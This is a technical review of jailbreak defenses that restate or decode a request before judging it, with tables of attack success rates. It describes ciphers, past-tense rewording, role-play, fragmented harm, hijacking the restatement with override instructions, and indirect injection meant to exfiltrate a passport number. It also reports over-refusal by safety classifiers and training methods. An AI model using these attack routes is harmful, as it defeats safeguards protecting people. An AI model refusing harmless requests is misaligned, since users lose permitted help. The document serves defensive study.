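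The grader compared each response with the original harmful request, so an informative response to the harmless version could count as a success for the attacker. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to this mismatch between the grader and the model's policy, rather than to the model failing to follow its rules. That is a fair defense of the model, but it is less reassuring for a service that wants to keep the information from someone with the original harmful purpose.

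No restatement would have changed the outcome, as with the pyrotechnics question OpenAI gave o3. The developer has to decide which information is too dangerous to give anyone and write that into the rules.

Something similar happened when Zaremba and colleagues put harmful requests into the past tense and filled the prompt with examples of compliance. Attack success reached 25%, compared with less than 5% for the original wording, and more reasoning didn't appear to help. Many of the responses turned out to be hard to classify, because a question about how people once did something can be a history question. Even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer to an ambiguous request was harmful.

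Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model has to meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate the parts of its input, for example instructions from data.
2. Safety specifications exist that say what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows those specifications.
4. It can apply them to a particular case, including one unlike anything in its training.

Their experiments show that additional reasoning helps with the fourth, but they don't test whether it helps with the other three. Deliberative alignment addresses the third by putting the rules in the model's weights, and a policy-reading judge addresses it by putting them in the prompt. The second depends on the people who write the rules. Decoding is mostly part of the fourth, since a model has to recognize a request in an unfamiliar form before it can apply a rule to it. But some disguises also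 exploit weaknesses in the first by mixing instructions with text that the model should treat as data.

Developers can use the reasoning trace to diagnose failures. If the model restates the request correctly and cites the right rule but reaches the wrong conclusion, more reasoning may help. If the restatement is correct but no rule covers the request, the policy needs revising. Attackers can try to shorten or divert the reasoning, so the model doesn't always use the amount the developer set.

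### When the input itself misleads

Reasoning can also come too late to help. Zaremba and colleagues showed a version of o1 some images that other researchers had altered, almost invisibly, to mislead a different model. More reasoning improved its accuracy, but only within a range of about 54% to 60%. Its accuracy on the unaltered versions was between 88% and 93%, so more reasoning closed at most a fifth of the gap.

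Zaremba and colleagues directly tuned the numerical values at a few positions in the text input, as in the attack on SENTINEL. Longer reasoning helped the model resist the attack in nearly all of these tests. But when they did not limit the size of the values, tuning a modest number of positions brought attack success close to 100%.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, examines why the benefit of extra reasoning fades when attackers can use images or the model's internal gradients. It proposes that extra reasoning helps when the parts of an attacked input still resemble things the model saw in training. In one vision-language model built on gpt-oss-20b, longer reasoning added little protection until the researchers made the image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, more resistant to attackers' changes to images. Longer reasoning then added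 significant protection.

A model can reason about a request written in cipher if it can read the letters and knows how ciphers work. But if it misreads a message in a rare language, it will reason about the wrong request. Translating the message or running it through a fixed decoder before the model sees it can then help more than a longer reasoning trace, and may also make the longer trace worth the extra compute.

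### What the newest models rely on

The leading developers supplement the model's own judgment with other safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the generally available form, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos, the form for vetted users, has more permissive safeguards in those areas.

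Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak against Fable 5.1. Although the model is more capable than the previous Mythos model, its results on the standard safety tests, which cover the usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, were mixed by comparison. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also has sections on jailbreak robustness that are separate from its section on safety training.

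The separate safeguards also over-refuse. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless and borderline cybersecurity requests. They produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

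## Whether the restatement or the reasoning changes the decision

A defense that restates requests can block more attacks for two reasons. The restatement may reveal harm that the model had missed, or the extra instructions, which usually mention safety, may make the model more likely to refuse any request. A better decoder is worthwhile if the restatement explains the improvement. If the extra instructions explain it, the defense will also make the model refuse some harmless requests, and a single sentence about safety might protect as well with much less computation.

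The earlier formula can separate these effects. Let *d₀*, *r₀* and *u₀* be the values without the defense, where *d₀* is the share of disguised requests whose harm the model recognizes unaided, and let *d₁*, *r₁* and *u₁* be the values with it. The share blocked then changes by

(d₁ − d₀)(r₀ − u₀) + d₁(r₁ − r₀) + (1 − d₁)(u₁ − u₀)

The first term is the gain from better decoding with an unchanged judge. The rest comes from the judge refusing more often. Harmless requests help separate the two effects, because a generally more cautious judge refuses more of them, which better decoding doesn't necessarily cause.

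### Deleting the stated intention

Zhang and colleagues tested how much Intention Analysis depends on a correct restatement. They used 320 hand-written jailbreaks from the DAN collection and replaced the model's stated intention with either a meaningless placeholder or random tokens. Attack success rose as they replaced more of the intentions, but it stayed below 10% even when none was correct. For Vicuna-7B, an attack success rate of 10% would still preserve about 85% of the reduction the intact defense achieved on the full DAN set.

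On these prompts, then, an accurate written restatement explains only a small part of the benefit. But the test left other possible causes in place. Both instructions kept their safety wording, and the model could still work out the request from the original message without writing it down. In several printed examples, the first reply states the intention and also declines the request. If the test replaced only the stated intention, that refusal stayed in the conversation and may have encouraged another.

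Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the format of the exchange. They cite research in which examples in a prompt helped a model almost as much when their labels were random as when they were correct. The comparison is loose because the format here includes two safety instructions. A version with the same two calls and no safety wording would have been a better control.

They also measured attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different parts of its input. With the defense, Vicuna-13B put less attention on the jailbreak text in every layer. This is weak evidence that the intention drew attention away from the attack, because attention weights add up to one and any added text can take a share of that total. Testing neutral text of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from length alone.

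### A reminder with no decoding

Self-Reminder, a defense in the same tests, puts a safety reminder in the system prompt without requiring a restatement. The table shows attack success rates averaged over four or five kinds of attack, depending on the model.

| Target model | No defense | Safety reminder | Intention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.8% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.5% | 1.03% | 0.03% |
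| GPT-3.5 | 3.96% | 0.78% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60.0% | 5.40% | 3.73% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 72.5% | 21.9% | 2.92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 48.0% | 2.85% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1% | 49.8% | 1.11% |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 70.0% | 51.3% | 8.34% |

On Llama-3-8B, the whole difference comes from about five answers to the 1,560 DAN prompts, since both defenses blocked everything else. This result gives no reason to add a restatement on that model, but it can't show that restating is useless, because the reminder left almost nothing to improve.

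For Vicuna-7B, by contrast, Intention Analysis does more than remind the model about safety. The reminder cut the success rate of odd-token strings from 83% to 11%, but role-play refined by automated search still worked 98.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% under Intention Analysis. Decoding could explain this gap, but so could the second call, the placement of the instructions next to the request, or the safety text the model writes before it answers. On the DAN prompts, attacks still succeeded 41.3% of the time with the reminder. If the rate stayed below 10% with the model's intentions deleted, as the deletion test suggests, the procedure itself accounts for most of the difference.

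Another defense in these tests asks the model whether the user's message is harmful, without first asking what the user wants. On Vicuna-13B, it cut the success rate of the DAN prompts from 60.0% to 7.2%, but nested stories succeeded 98.8% of the time with or without it. Intention Analysis stopped all the nested stories. This is consistent with the model needing to decode nested stories before judging them, though the two defenses' instructions also differed in other ways.

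These results don't show how much of the protection came from indiscriminate refusal, because Zhang and colleagues checked helpfulness with general questions and knowledge tests, which contain few harmless requests that sound harmful.

### Restating without safety wording

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, come closer to providing the missing control. One of their defenses asks the model to state the intention behind a request, without mentioning safety, then gives that statement back to the model as a hint. They distinguish "safety shift", which is general wariness, from "harmfulness discrimination", which is a better separation of harmful from harmless requests. Their main tests used LLaVA-1.5, an older model that takes both images and text.

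The paper uses two sets of requests. In the first, the harmful words appear in an image instead of the text, so the model has to combine the two. In the second, the harmful requests are stated openly and the harmless ones look suspicious. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Defense | Hidden harm blocked | Ordinary harmless requests answered | Open harm blocked | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered |
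|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Stated intention, no safety wording | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Safety reminder | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Both | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |

Against hidden harm, stating the intention added one percentage point and the reminder added six, but together they added thirty. The formula predicts this kind of result. If a model rarely refuses even when the harm is visible, *r₀* − *u₀* is small and better decoding adds little. A reminder that raises *r* also adds little while *d* is low. The term *d₁*(*r₁* − *r₀*) becomes large only when both *d* and *r* increase.

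The 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern more weakly on hidden harm. It blocked 10% of requests without a defense, 11% with the intention, 18% with the reminder and 27% with both. On open harm, it blocked 47% with the reminder alone and 49% with both, a small difference that is expected when there is little to decode.

However, the reminder in these tests also told the model to examine the image for text that might suggest harm, which is a decoding instruction. A reminder that only listed a safety policy blocked just 8% of the hidden harm on the smaller model. With the combination, the smaller model also answered 10 percentage points fewer of the suspicious-looking harmless requests than with the reminder alone.

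Long and colleagues found the same two effects in newer image-reading models and in Llama-3.1-8B on text alone. For those comparisons, they asked each model whether it would refuse and measured the probability of a yes. On LLaVA, ranking the defenses this way agreed only moderately with ranking them by the model's actual answers (a rank correlation of 0.59). The models were somewhat more cautious when asked for a verdict than when asked for an answer, which supports asking for a verdict first.

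### A decision visible at the first token

The same question applies to the traces of reasoning models. A trace can include a restatement of the request, a rule and a verdict without changing the outcome. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora argued in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026) that this is mostly what happens in current open models.

*Decode then judge* tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Both sets were deliberately hard. The harmful prompts were 2,000 from the adversarial part of WildJailbreak and 500 from an expert-written set on security risks. The harmless prompts came from over-refusal benchmarks. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

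Ri and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the final outcome from the model's internal representation of the first token in the trace. They report an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95 across the models. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would give 0.5. When the probe had to choose between refusal and answer, its average accuracy over the two outcomes was 76% to 88%. The identity of the first token predicted almost nothing. The signal was weak through most of the user's message and rose sharply near its end, before the model had written anything.

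Next they cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If *q* is the share of refusals among those answers, their measure of disagreement is the average of

4q(1 − q)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. It was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut. For comparison, a 95-to-5 split gives 0.19.

They also compared each model with thinking switched on and off, sampling 32 answers per prompt in each condition. The majority outcome stayed the same for between 70% and 97% of prompts. Thinking made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more and the other three comply more, and no model improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

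These results still show that the trace affects some decisions, with changes in up to 30% of prompts, but those changes do not reliably improve the decisions.

### Sentences that change sides

Ri and colleagues also looked for deliberation in the text of the traces. Three other language models labeled each sentence in a sample of traces as neutral or as leaning toward refusal or compliance. Only 15% to 34% of traces switched between the two sides. For each switch, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers from the trace just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers, and roughly three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

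The switches that did matter moved the outcome in the direction the text implied 87% to 98% of the time. Models rarely write a real reconsideration, but they usually act on it when they do.

The labels leave out the most important step in decode-then-judge, which is restating the request. The labeling instructions class that step as neutral, so a trace that deciphers a message and then turns toward refusal is counted as having no switch. The analysis measures argument between two positions, which a model may not need once it can read the request.

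### What safety interventions did

Ri and colleagues then applied nine published safety methods to the four models. Three act while the model reasons: one opens the trace with a sentence about thinking of safety first, another inserts reminders at certain points, and a third regularly checks whether the text so far is harmful. The other six retrain the model. No method lowered both the share of harmful prompts answered and the share of harmless prompts refused on any model. Each cell in the table gives these two shares in that order.

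| Model | No added method | Opening safety sentence | Training on STAR-1 | RAPO (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 41.0% / 45.5% | 34.7% / 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 39.2% / 49.8% | 17.7% / 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 55.4% / 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 71.7% / 14.8% | 44.0% / 67.5% |

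With the opening safety sentence, Phi-4-Reasoning refused 71.9% of the harmless prompts and 68.1% of the harmful ones, so it refused often without telling the two apart. Training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples, had made weakly protected models much safer in earlier tests, but it made GPT-OSS-20B answer harmful prompts far more often. OpenAI had already trained that model with deliberative alignment, and the new examples may have overwritten some of that training.

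Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly trade one error for the other. Their own numbers suggest a more mixed result. Signal detection theory offers a measure of how well a model separates two groups, however cautious it is:

s = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Lowering the model's threshold for refusal leaves *s* unchanged if each prompt has a suspicion score, the model refuses prompts that score above the threshold, and the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. On Olmo, *s* rises from 0.26 to 0.53 with the opening sentence and to 0.93 with RAPO. On Qwen, it rises from 0.43 to 0.63 and 0.78, respectively. On Phi, it falls from 0.36 to below zero with either method. On GPT-OSS, the opening sentence barely changes it, while RAPO lowers it to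 below zero.

Some of these methods helped two of the models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and also made them refuse more often. RAPO's gains may partly come from training on prompts similar to those in the test, because 300 of its 800 reinforcement-learning prompts came from WildJailbreak's training data, and WildJailbreak also supplied most of the harmful test prompts.

The methods that act during reasoning also reduced switches between positions, by more than 60% on Olmo. Ri and colleagues interpret this as less deliberation. It could also mean that the model reached a verdict sooner, though on Phi that verdict was clearly no better. More important for a builder, none of these three methods has the model write down what the user wants. They test how reminders affect a reasoning model and provide little evidence about restatement.

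### Why an early prediction doesn't make reasoning idle

A teacher can often predict from an exam question whether a student will get it right, but the student still has to work out the answer. A probe can similarly predict a conclusion by picking up features of the prompt that make it likely. To show that reasoning is unnecessary, an experiment has to remove or change it. Switching thinking off does that, so it is stronger evidence than the probe.

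The cut-off test appears to make the model answer directly from the shortened trace. If the answers agree at the 20% cut-off, the model is consistent at that point, but the remaining 80% of the trace could still change its answer. For example, if a model always complied when cut off at 20% and always refused after finishing, the disagreement score would be zero at both points, even though the later reasoning had reversed every decision.

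An encoded request could behave this way. In the ROT13 example, o1 wrote out the substitution letter by letter before it identified what the user wanted. If a model can't decipher a message without writing it out, its state at the first token can't represent the harm. That state might still reflect a general suspicion of coded messages, which a probe could use, but the suspicion would apply equally to a harmless puzzle.

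The harmful prompts from WildJailbreak include disguises, mostly fictional or misleading framing in readable language. A model can absorb that kind of text in a single pass. Ri and colleagues say they don't directly study jailbreak attacks, and they did not compare plain and disguised versions of the same request. They also cite research on ordinary reasoning problems in which early internal states reveal the answers to easy questions much better than the answers to hard ones. A request written in cipher is plausibly more like the hard questions.

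The choice of models also matters. These four have at most about 20 billion parameters, and only GPT-OSS-20B was trained with deliberative alignment. It was also the only one that refused more with thinking on, which is consistent with the gains from longer reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues measured in o1.

### Changing the trace changes the answer

The best evidence that traces matter comes from experiments that hold the prompt fixed and vary the trace. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) used 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline, to study four open models, two of which Ri and colleagues also tested. For each prompt, they generated five traces, and from each trace five answers, which they scored from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

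In all four models, answers to the same prompt varied considerably more between traces than within a trace, so the prompt alone did not settle the outcome. On some prompts, one trace led to refusal every time and another to compliance every time. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the trace left almost no variation (an average standard deviation of 0.003).

This fits Pathmanathan and Huang's finding that a model which gives one unsafe answer will often give mostly safe ones when sampled again. It also fits the results from Ri and colleagues better than it first seems, because a probe can predict most outcomes correctly while a minority of prompts could still get either a safe or an unsafe answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues focused their closer analysis on such prompts.

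On those prompts they let the model continue its reasoning from later and later points. In a distilled model (one trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1), the outcome was often settled by the end of the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it formed gradually over the whole trace. The difference could come from training, since GPT-OSS-20B learned partly through reinforcement learning on safety, but the models also differ in size and family.

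The distilled model's first sentence was usually a restatement, and its wording strongly affected whether the model complied. For one request about identity theft, average compliance scores were 0.98 and 0.87 after two openings that described the model itself as trying to figure out how someone could do it, and 0.07 and 0.00 after two that described someone as asking how to do it. All four openings named the crime correctly. They had broadly similar effects on a second model with the same teacher.

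An accurate restatement can therefore still fail, which complicates the split between decoding and judging. SAID was similarly sensitive to the words placed before its summaries. A builder who controls the format should have the restatement describe a request from a user and test that wording against alternatives. The change is easy to make, although the evidence for it comes from small distilled models.

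Editing a model's internal state gives a similar result. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed one internal state near the start of the reasoning trace and let the model write the rest unaided. On an 8-billion-parameter distilled model, the share of outputs with both a safe trace and a safe answer rose from 29% to 82%, while refusals of harmless requests stayed near their previous level. At one early position, about 98% of the net gain passed through the next token the model wrote. The written trace carried the effect, but a small early change was enough to redirect it without long deliberation.

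The same holds for at least one separate judge. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons in internal states instead of text. Replacing those states with ones from an example with the opposite correct verdict generally lowered the model's confidence in the right verdict.

For encoded requests, the most useful experiment would be to cut the trace just before and just after the deciphered text and sample answers from both points. A large rise in refusals would show that decoding changed the decision. Swapping in a wrong decoding of a harmless message would show whether the model relies on the decoded content or only on having done the decoding. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses a related method, inserting flawed steps into a trace and tracking both the answer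 and the model's internal safety signal. Its hypothesis is that such changes matter most in hard cases, where the model needs its reasoning, and least in easy ones.

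## How the decoding step fails and how attackers aim at it

Most failures of the decoding step lower *d*, the share of disguised requests whose restatement shows the harm. When the restatement doesn't show the harm, even a strict judge has no reason to refuse. The defense papers report rates for several of these failures, usually for attackers who didn't know about the defense. A defense-aware attacker, who tests attempts against the whole defended system and adjusts to it, usually succeeds more often.

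### The restatement keeps the disguise

A good paraphrase can preserve a request's disguise. In the heist example from Wang, Bai and colleagues, the paraphraser changed almost every phrase but still cast the model as a criminal strategist and told it to begin with an agreeing phrase. A model's description of the user's intention can also preserve the disguise. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, described a hacking request as research for a story.

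Restatements that keep part of the attacker's disguise are fairly easy to find in logs. A plain request doesn't need a character, a fictional setting or an instruction about how the answer should begin, so any of these in a restatement is probably left over from the disguise. A defense can check for them and ask for a second restatement if it finds one. Limiting the restatement to one short sentence also leaves less room for the story. Another option is to infer the request from a draft answer, which avoids the attacker's wording altogether.

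### The decoder cannot read the encoding

Wang, Bai and colleagues list ciphers as a limit of backtranslation. If a draft is in a cipher that the model inferring the request can't read, the filter would probably let the draft through.

Models differ a lot in which ciphers they can read. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on decoding nine ciphers, scoring each result from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the original text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least 0.96 on three simple ciphers: Caesar (which shifts each letter along the alphabet), Atbash (which reverses the alphabet) and Morse code. GPT-4o did about as well on Caesar and Morse but scored only 0.39 on Atbash. GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.34 and 0.66 on the three, and the other two models scored below 0.3. No model could read the harder ciphers.

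If GPT-4o had decoded messages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would have misread most of the Atbash messages that Claude could read. Newer models read more ciphers, but a small decoder can still be worse at reading them than a large target model.

A filter that reads only the encoded message has the same problem. Without an added defense, GPT-4o exactly decoded 76% of harmful instructions written in a Caesar cipher. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, reduced this to 73% when it checked the input and to 7% when it checked the output. A perplexity filter reacted to the type of cipher rather than to whether the message was harmful. It cut exact decoding of harmless Caesar messages from 90% to 10%, but GPT-4o still decoded 86% of harmful Morse instructions with the filter in place.

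When the decoder can't read a message, its restatement is often empty, garbled or oddly generic. The decoder should therefore have an explicit way to flag a message it can't read, so that the defense can hold the target model's answer for a separate check. Using the target model as the decoder closes the capability gap between the two, and a fixed program can handle standard encodings.

### Text in the input takes over the restating step

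A language model that restates a message may follow instructions inside it. Chen, Wang and colleagues, who developed SENTINEL, found this failure in both versions of Intention Analysis. In the one-call version, a message told the model to disregard earlier directions and adopt a persona, and the model gave a harmful answer without any analysis.

The next table gives attack success rates from their comparison. The average covers six attacks, including the three shown.

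| Target model | Defense | Odd-token strings | Role-play refined by search | Role-play from mutated templates | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One call | 4.7% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two calls | 1.0% | 9.3% | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | One call | 7.3% | 21.7% | 24.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Two calls | 2.7% | 12.0% | 13.0% | 8.8% |

These results are consistent with a prompt's instructions taking over the decoding step. Role-play prompts, which contain many readable instructions, succeeded much more often than odd-token strings, which contain few. A second call roughly halved the average success rate because it gave the model another chance to refuse. The comparison doesn't include success rates for these two models without the defense, so it can't show how much either version helped overall.

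The clearest signs of a takeover are a missing restatement, a reply in the wrong format or a reply much longer than the defense asked for. Ordinary code between the two calls can check for all three. A strict length limit on the first call seems especially useful because a detailed harmful answer won't fit in one sentence, though the comparison did not test one. Translation systems and fixed decoders are harder to take over.

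### Reasoning stops early or goes astray

When the restatement happens inside a reasoning trace, an attacker can interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues tested an attack that makes a model reason less than the developer intended. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview, but they tried only one version and suspect another might have worked on the larger model.

They also found the opposite problem. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases with typical amounts of reasoning. In some of these long cases, the model seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. In some runs, an automated attacker also learned to distract the model with unrelated work. This doesn't prove that extra reasoning caused the failures, since harder cases may lead to both longer reasoning and mistakes.

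The amount of reasoning is easy to measure, so a service can flag traces that are unusually short or long for the type of request. This would catch only some attacks, because the amount of reasoning hardly changed in most of the other attacks that Zaremba and colleagues tried. A developer could also require the trace to contain a restatement before the model answers, which would catch traces of any length that skip the decoding step.

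### The harm is spread out

Even an accurate restatement can look innocent if the attacker has divided the harm into pieces or mixed it with harmless content. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared six attacks, and the one that mixes harmful and harmless requests in one message succeeded most often against both two-call Intention Analysis (10.3% on Llama and 13.3% on Qwen) and SENTINEL (6.3% and 8.7%). A one-sentence summary may describe only the harmless part of such a message. A sensible change to test would be asking for a list of everything the user wants and judging each item.

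Defenses that read only the prompt have trouble with attacks that split one request into fragments. On Llama-2-7B, IBProtector, a trained filter that removes suspicious words from the prompt, held the success rates of six other attacks to 3% or less, but it reduced the fragment attack's rate only from 12.3% to 9.7%. SENTINEL reduced it much more.

These tests put all the fragments in one message. An attacker can also spread them over a conversation, several conversations or several accounts, and then each restatement may be correct. A service can restate the whole conversation and also check the combined answers for harm. If the fragments arrive from unconnected accounts, there may be no pattern to find, and only limiting the information itself can help.

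### The decoded text is harmful or reaches the user

Decoding can itself produce harmful text. Maskey and colleagues distinguish refusing an encoded harmful instruction from not writing harmful text, two kinds of safety that a single attack success rate combines. When a user asks a model only to decode a message, decoding a harmful question gives the user no dangerous information, but decoding a harmful answer means the model writes that answer out.

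A model should be more careful about decoding harmful answers than harmful questions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the reverse. With the Caesar cipher, it exactly decoded 99% of harmless texts, 78% of harmful answers and 64% of harmful questions. GPT-4o decoded 90% of harmless texts, 95% of harmful answers and 76% of harmful questions, so it showed no sign of holding back harmful answers. The harmful answers were mostly short opening lines with little usable information, so these figures are better evidence of the models' caution than of actual harm.

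When GPT-4o examined its own output, its rate of exact decoding in the Caesar cipher fell to 5% for harmful answers and stayed at 94% for harmless texts. But the rate also fell to 10% for harmful questions, which Maskey and colleagues count as over-refusal. They would prefer the input check to warn the model that a message may be harmful, so that the model can still decode it and be careful about what it writes.

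In a decode-then-judge defense, the surrounding code should treat a decoder's refusal as a warning, like the paraphraser's apologies described earlier. If the code forwards the original message instead, the refusal helps the attacker.

The decoded text can also reach the user by accident, for example if a service displays the output of Intention Analysis's first call, which sometimes contains harmful text. Restatements and draft answers should stay on the server, and the final refusal shouldn't repeat them. Developers should also restrict access to the logs, where harmful drafts will accumulate.

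### When attackers know the defense

Wang, Bai and colleagues ran one attack, repeated rewording, against both the undefended model and the complete defended system. The table gives defense success rates against the unaware attacker first, then the aware one. SmoothLLM, an older defense, changes random characters in several copies of the message and takes a vote over the responses.

| Target model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Self-rating | Backtranslation |
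|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 70% → 28% | 78% → 64% | 66% → 46% | 88% → 76% |
| Llama-2-13B | 64% | 98% → 82% | 90% → 54% | 82% → 68% | 98% → 94% |
| Vicuna-13B | 8% | 76% → 2% | 80% → 4% | 32% → 6% | 94% → 56% |

Backtranslation held up best on all three models, but on Vicuna the share of successful attacks still rose from 6% to 44%. Paraphrasing lost all its measured benefit on Llama-2 and Vicuna, where the aware attacker did slightly better against the defended system than against the undefended model. Each rate comes from 50 requests, so those small differences may be due to chance.

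The attacker was a Vicuna-13B model with at most 60 attempts per request. That is weak by current standards, and a modern model would probably do better. Wang, Bai and colleagues also didn't test defense-aware versions of attacks that use a model's internal gradients or output probabilities. Those attacks need the probability of a chosen output, which is hard to define for a system with several stages, so the lack of a result doesn't show that backtranslation resists them.

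*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* looked at an attacker who knows the paraphraser's weights. In one demonstration, an optimized input made the paraphraser, Llama-2-7B, return a ten-token attack string exactly, so the attack survived paraphrasing. Jain and colleagues expected this to be much harder when the attacker doesn't know the paraphraser or its instructions. An attack designed to get past their perplexity filter was less successful, because the search had trouble finding strings that were both fluent and effective.

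The full-access attack on SENTINEL described earlier did not target its harm score, which may be easier to fool than its decoder. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that a fully informed attacker could reduce the detection rates of existing jailbreak detectors to nearly zero.

Defenses against instructions hidden in web pages and other data show similar drops. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that two prompt-based defenses let through as few as 1% of attacks in fixed tests but more than 95% of attacks adapted to them. Rewriting the untrusted text can work better. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a sanitizer that regenerates a tool's output without the hidden instructions. Attacks had noticeable success against it only after ten rounds of refinement that took the defense into account.

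### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of attackers who know about the defense and attackers who don't. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker hides instructions in something the model retrieves, such as an email or a calendar invitation. Here the attackers tried to make Gemini 2.0 send out the user's passport number. This differs from a jailbreak, but the paraphraser similarly has to pass on the content of an untrusted text without its effect on the model.

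Without a defense, the best attack prompt of each type succeeded at least 96% of the time. The table shows attack success rates against five of the eight defenses, first for an attacker who doesn't know about the defense and then for one who does.

| Defense | Rewording by an attacking model (TAP) | Rewording guided by a score (Actor Critic) | Odd-token search (Beam Search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the retrieved text | 77.4% → 95.2% | 53.0% → 31.2% | 17.6% → 4.8% |
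| Gemini reviews the text and its response | 18.0% → 26.0% | 44.2% → 54.6% | 21.2% → 66.2% |
| Separate checker that reads the retrieved text | 37.6% → 10.8% | 68.2% → 5.0% | 0.4% → 14.8% |
| Separate checker that never reads it | 0.4% → 3.0% | 0.2% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 1.2% → 10.8% | 5.8% → 8.4% | 0.2% → 0.0% |

When the attacker knew about the paraphrasing defense, the first attack did better and the other two did worse. Across all eight defenses, the aware attacker did at least as well as the unaware one in 16 of 24 cases. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses give an automated search such a noisy signal that it gets stuck, even though effective attacks exist. An attacker can use prompts from either search, so the higher of the two success rates for each attack is the better estimate. For paraphrasing, those rates are 95.2%, 53.0% and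 17.6%.

Paraphrasing had looked much better on the previous model, Gemini 1.5. In similar tests, with attackers who didn't know about the defense, it cut the success rates of two of the three attacks to 1% or less and the third to about 40%. The two sets of tests involved different tools, so the newer model may not be the only cause of the difference, but a result from one version clearly can't be assumed to hold for the next.

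The checker that never reads the retrieved text was the most reliable defense in the table. It takes the user's request and the model's response, and checks whether the response makes sense for that request. Shi and colleagues point out that injected instructions can also target a checker that reads the untrusted text.

A chat service can't copy this design directly to stop jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user who writes the request. The nearest equivalent is a judge that sees only the restatement or the draft answer. The attacker then has less direct influence over the judge, but still partly shapes both texts.

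### More parts to attack, more work for the attacker

A decoder is usually another language model that reads text from the attacker, so it can be misled, overloaded or given instructions much like the model it protects. Whether this extra weakness makes the whole system less safe depends on how the decoder is connected.

Backtranslation adds a check to the target model's own decision, so apart from random variation between runs, an attacker who fools the decoder does no better than against the undefended model. Paraphrasing replaces the input, so the attacker only needs a message whose paraphrase the target model would answer, even if the model would refuse the original. That can make an attack easier, which may be why paraphrasing sometimes did worse than no defense. A builder who has the choice should therefore use the restatement as an additional reason to refuse, and keep the target model's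 response to the original message as a separate check.

Extra parts also make the attacker do more work, which is the main reply to the worry about adding them. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* studied an odd-token attack that used 513,000 model evaluations, and found that such attacks took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. Jain and colleagues argue that a defense has value if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, even when an attacker with full knowledge could eventually break it.

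The rewording results allow a rough estimate of the increase. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker with *k* attempts succeeds with probability

s = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Taking *k* as 60 and solving for *p* gives the average number of attempts per success, 1/*p*, for an aware attacker.

| Target model | No defense | Paraphrase | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59 | 135 | 219 |
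| Llama-2-13B | 135 | 98 | 970 |
| Vicuna-13B | 24 | 19 | 104 |

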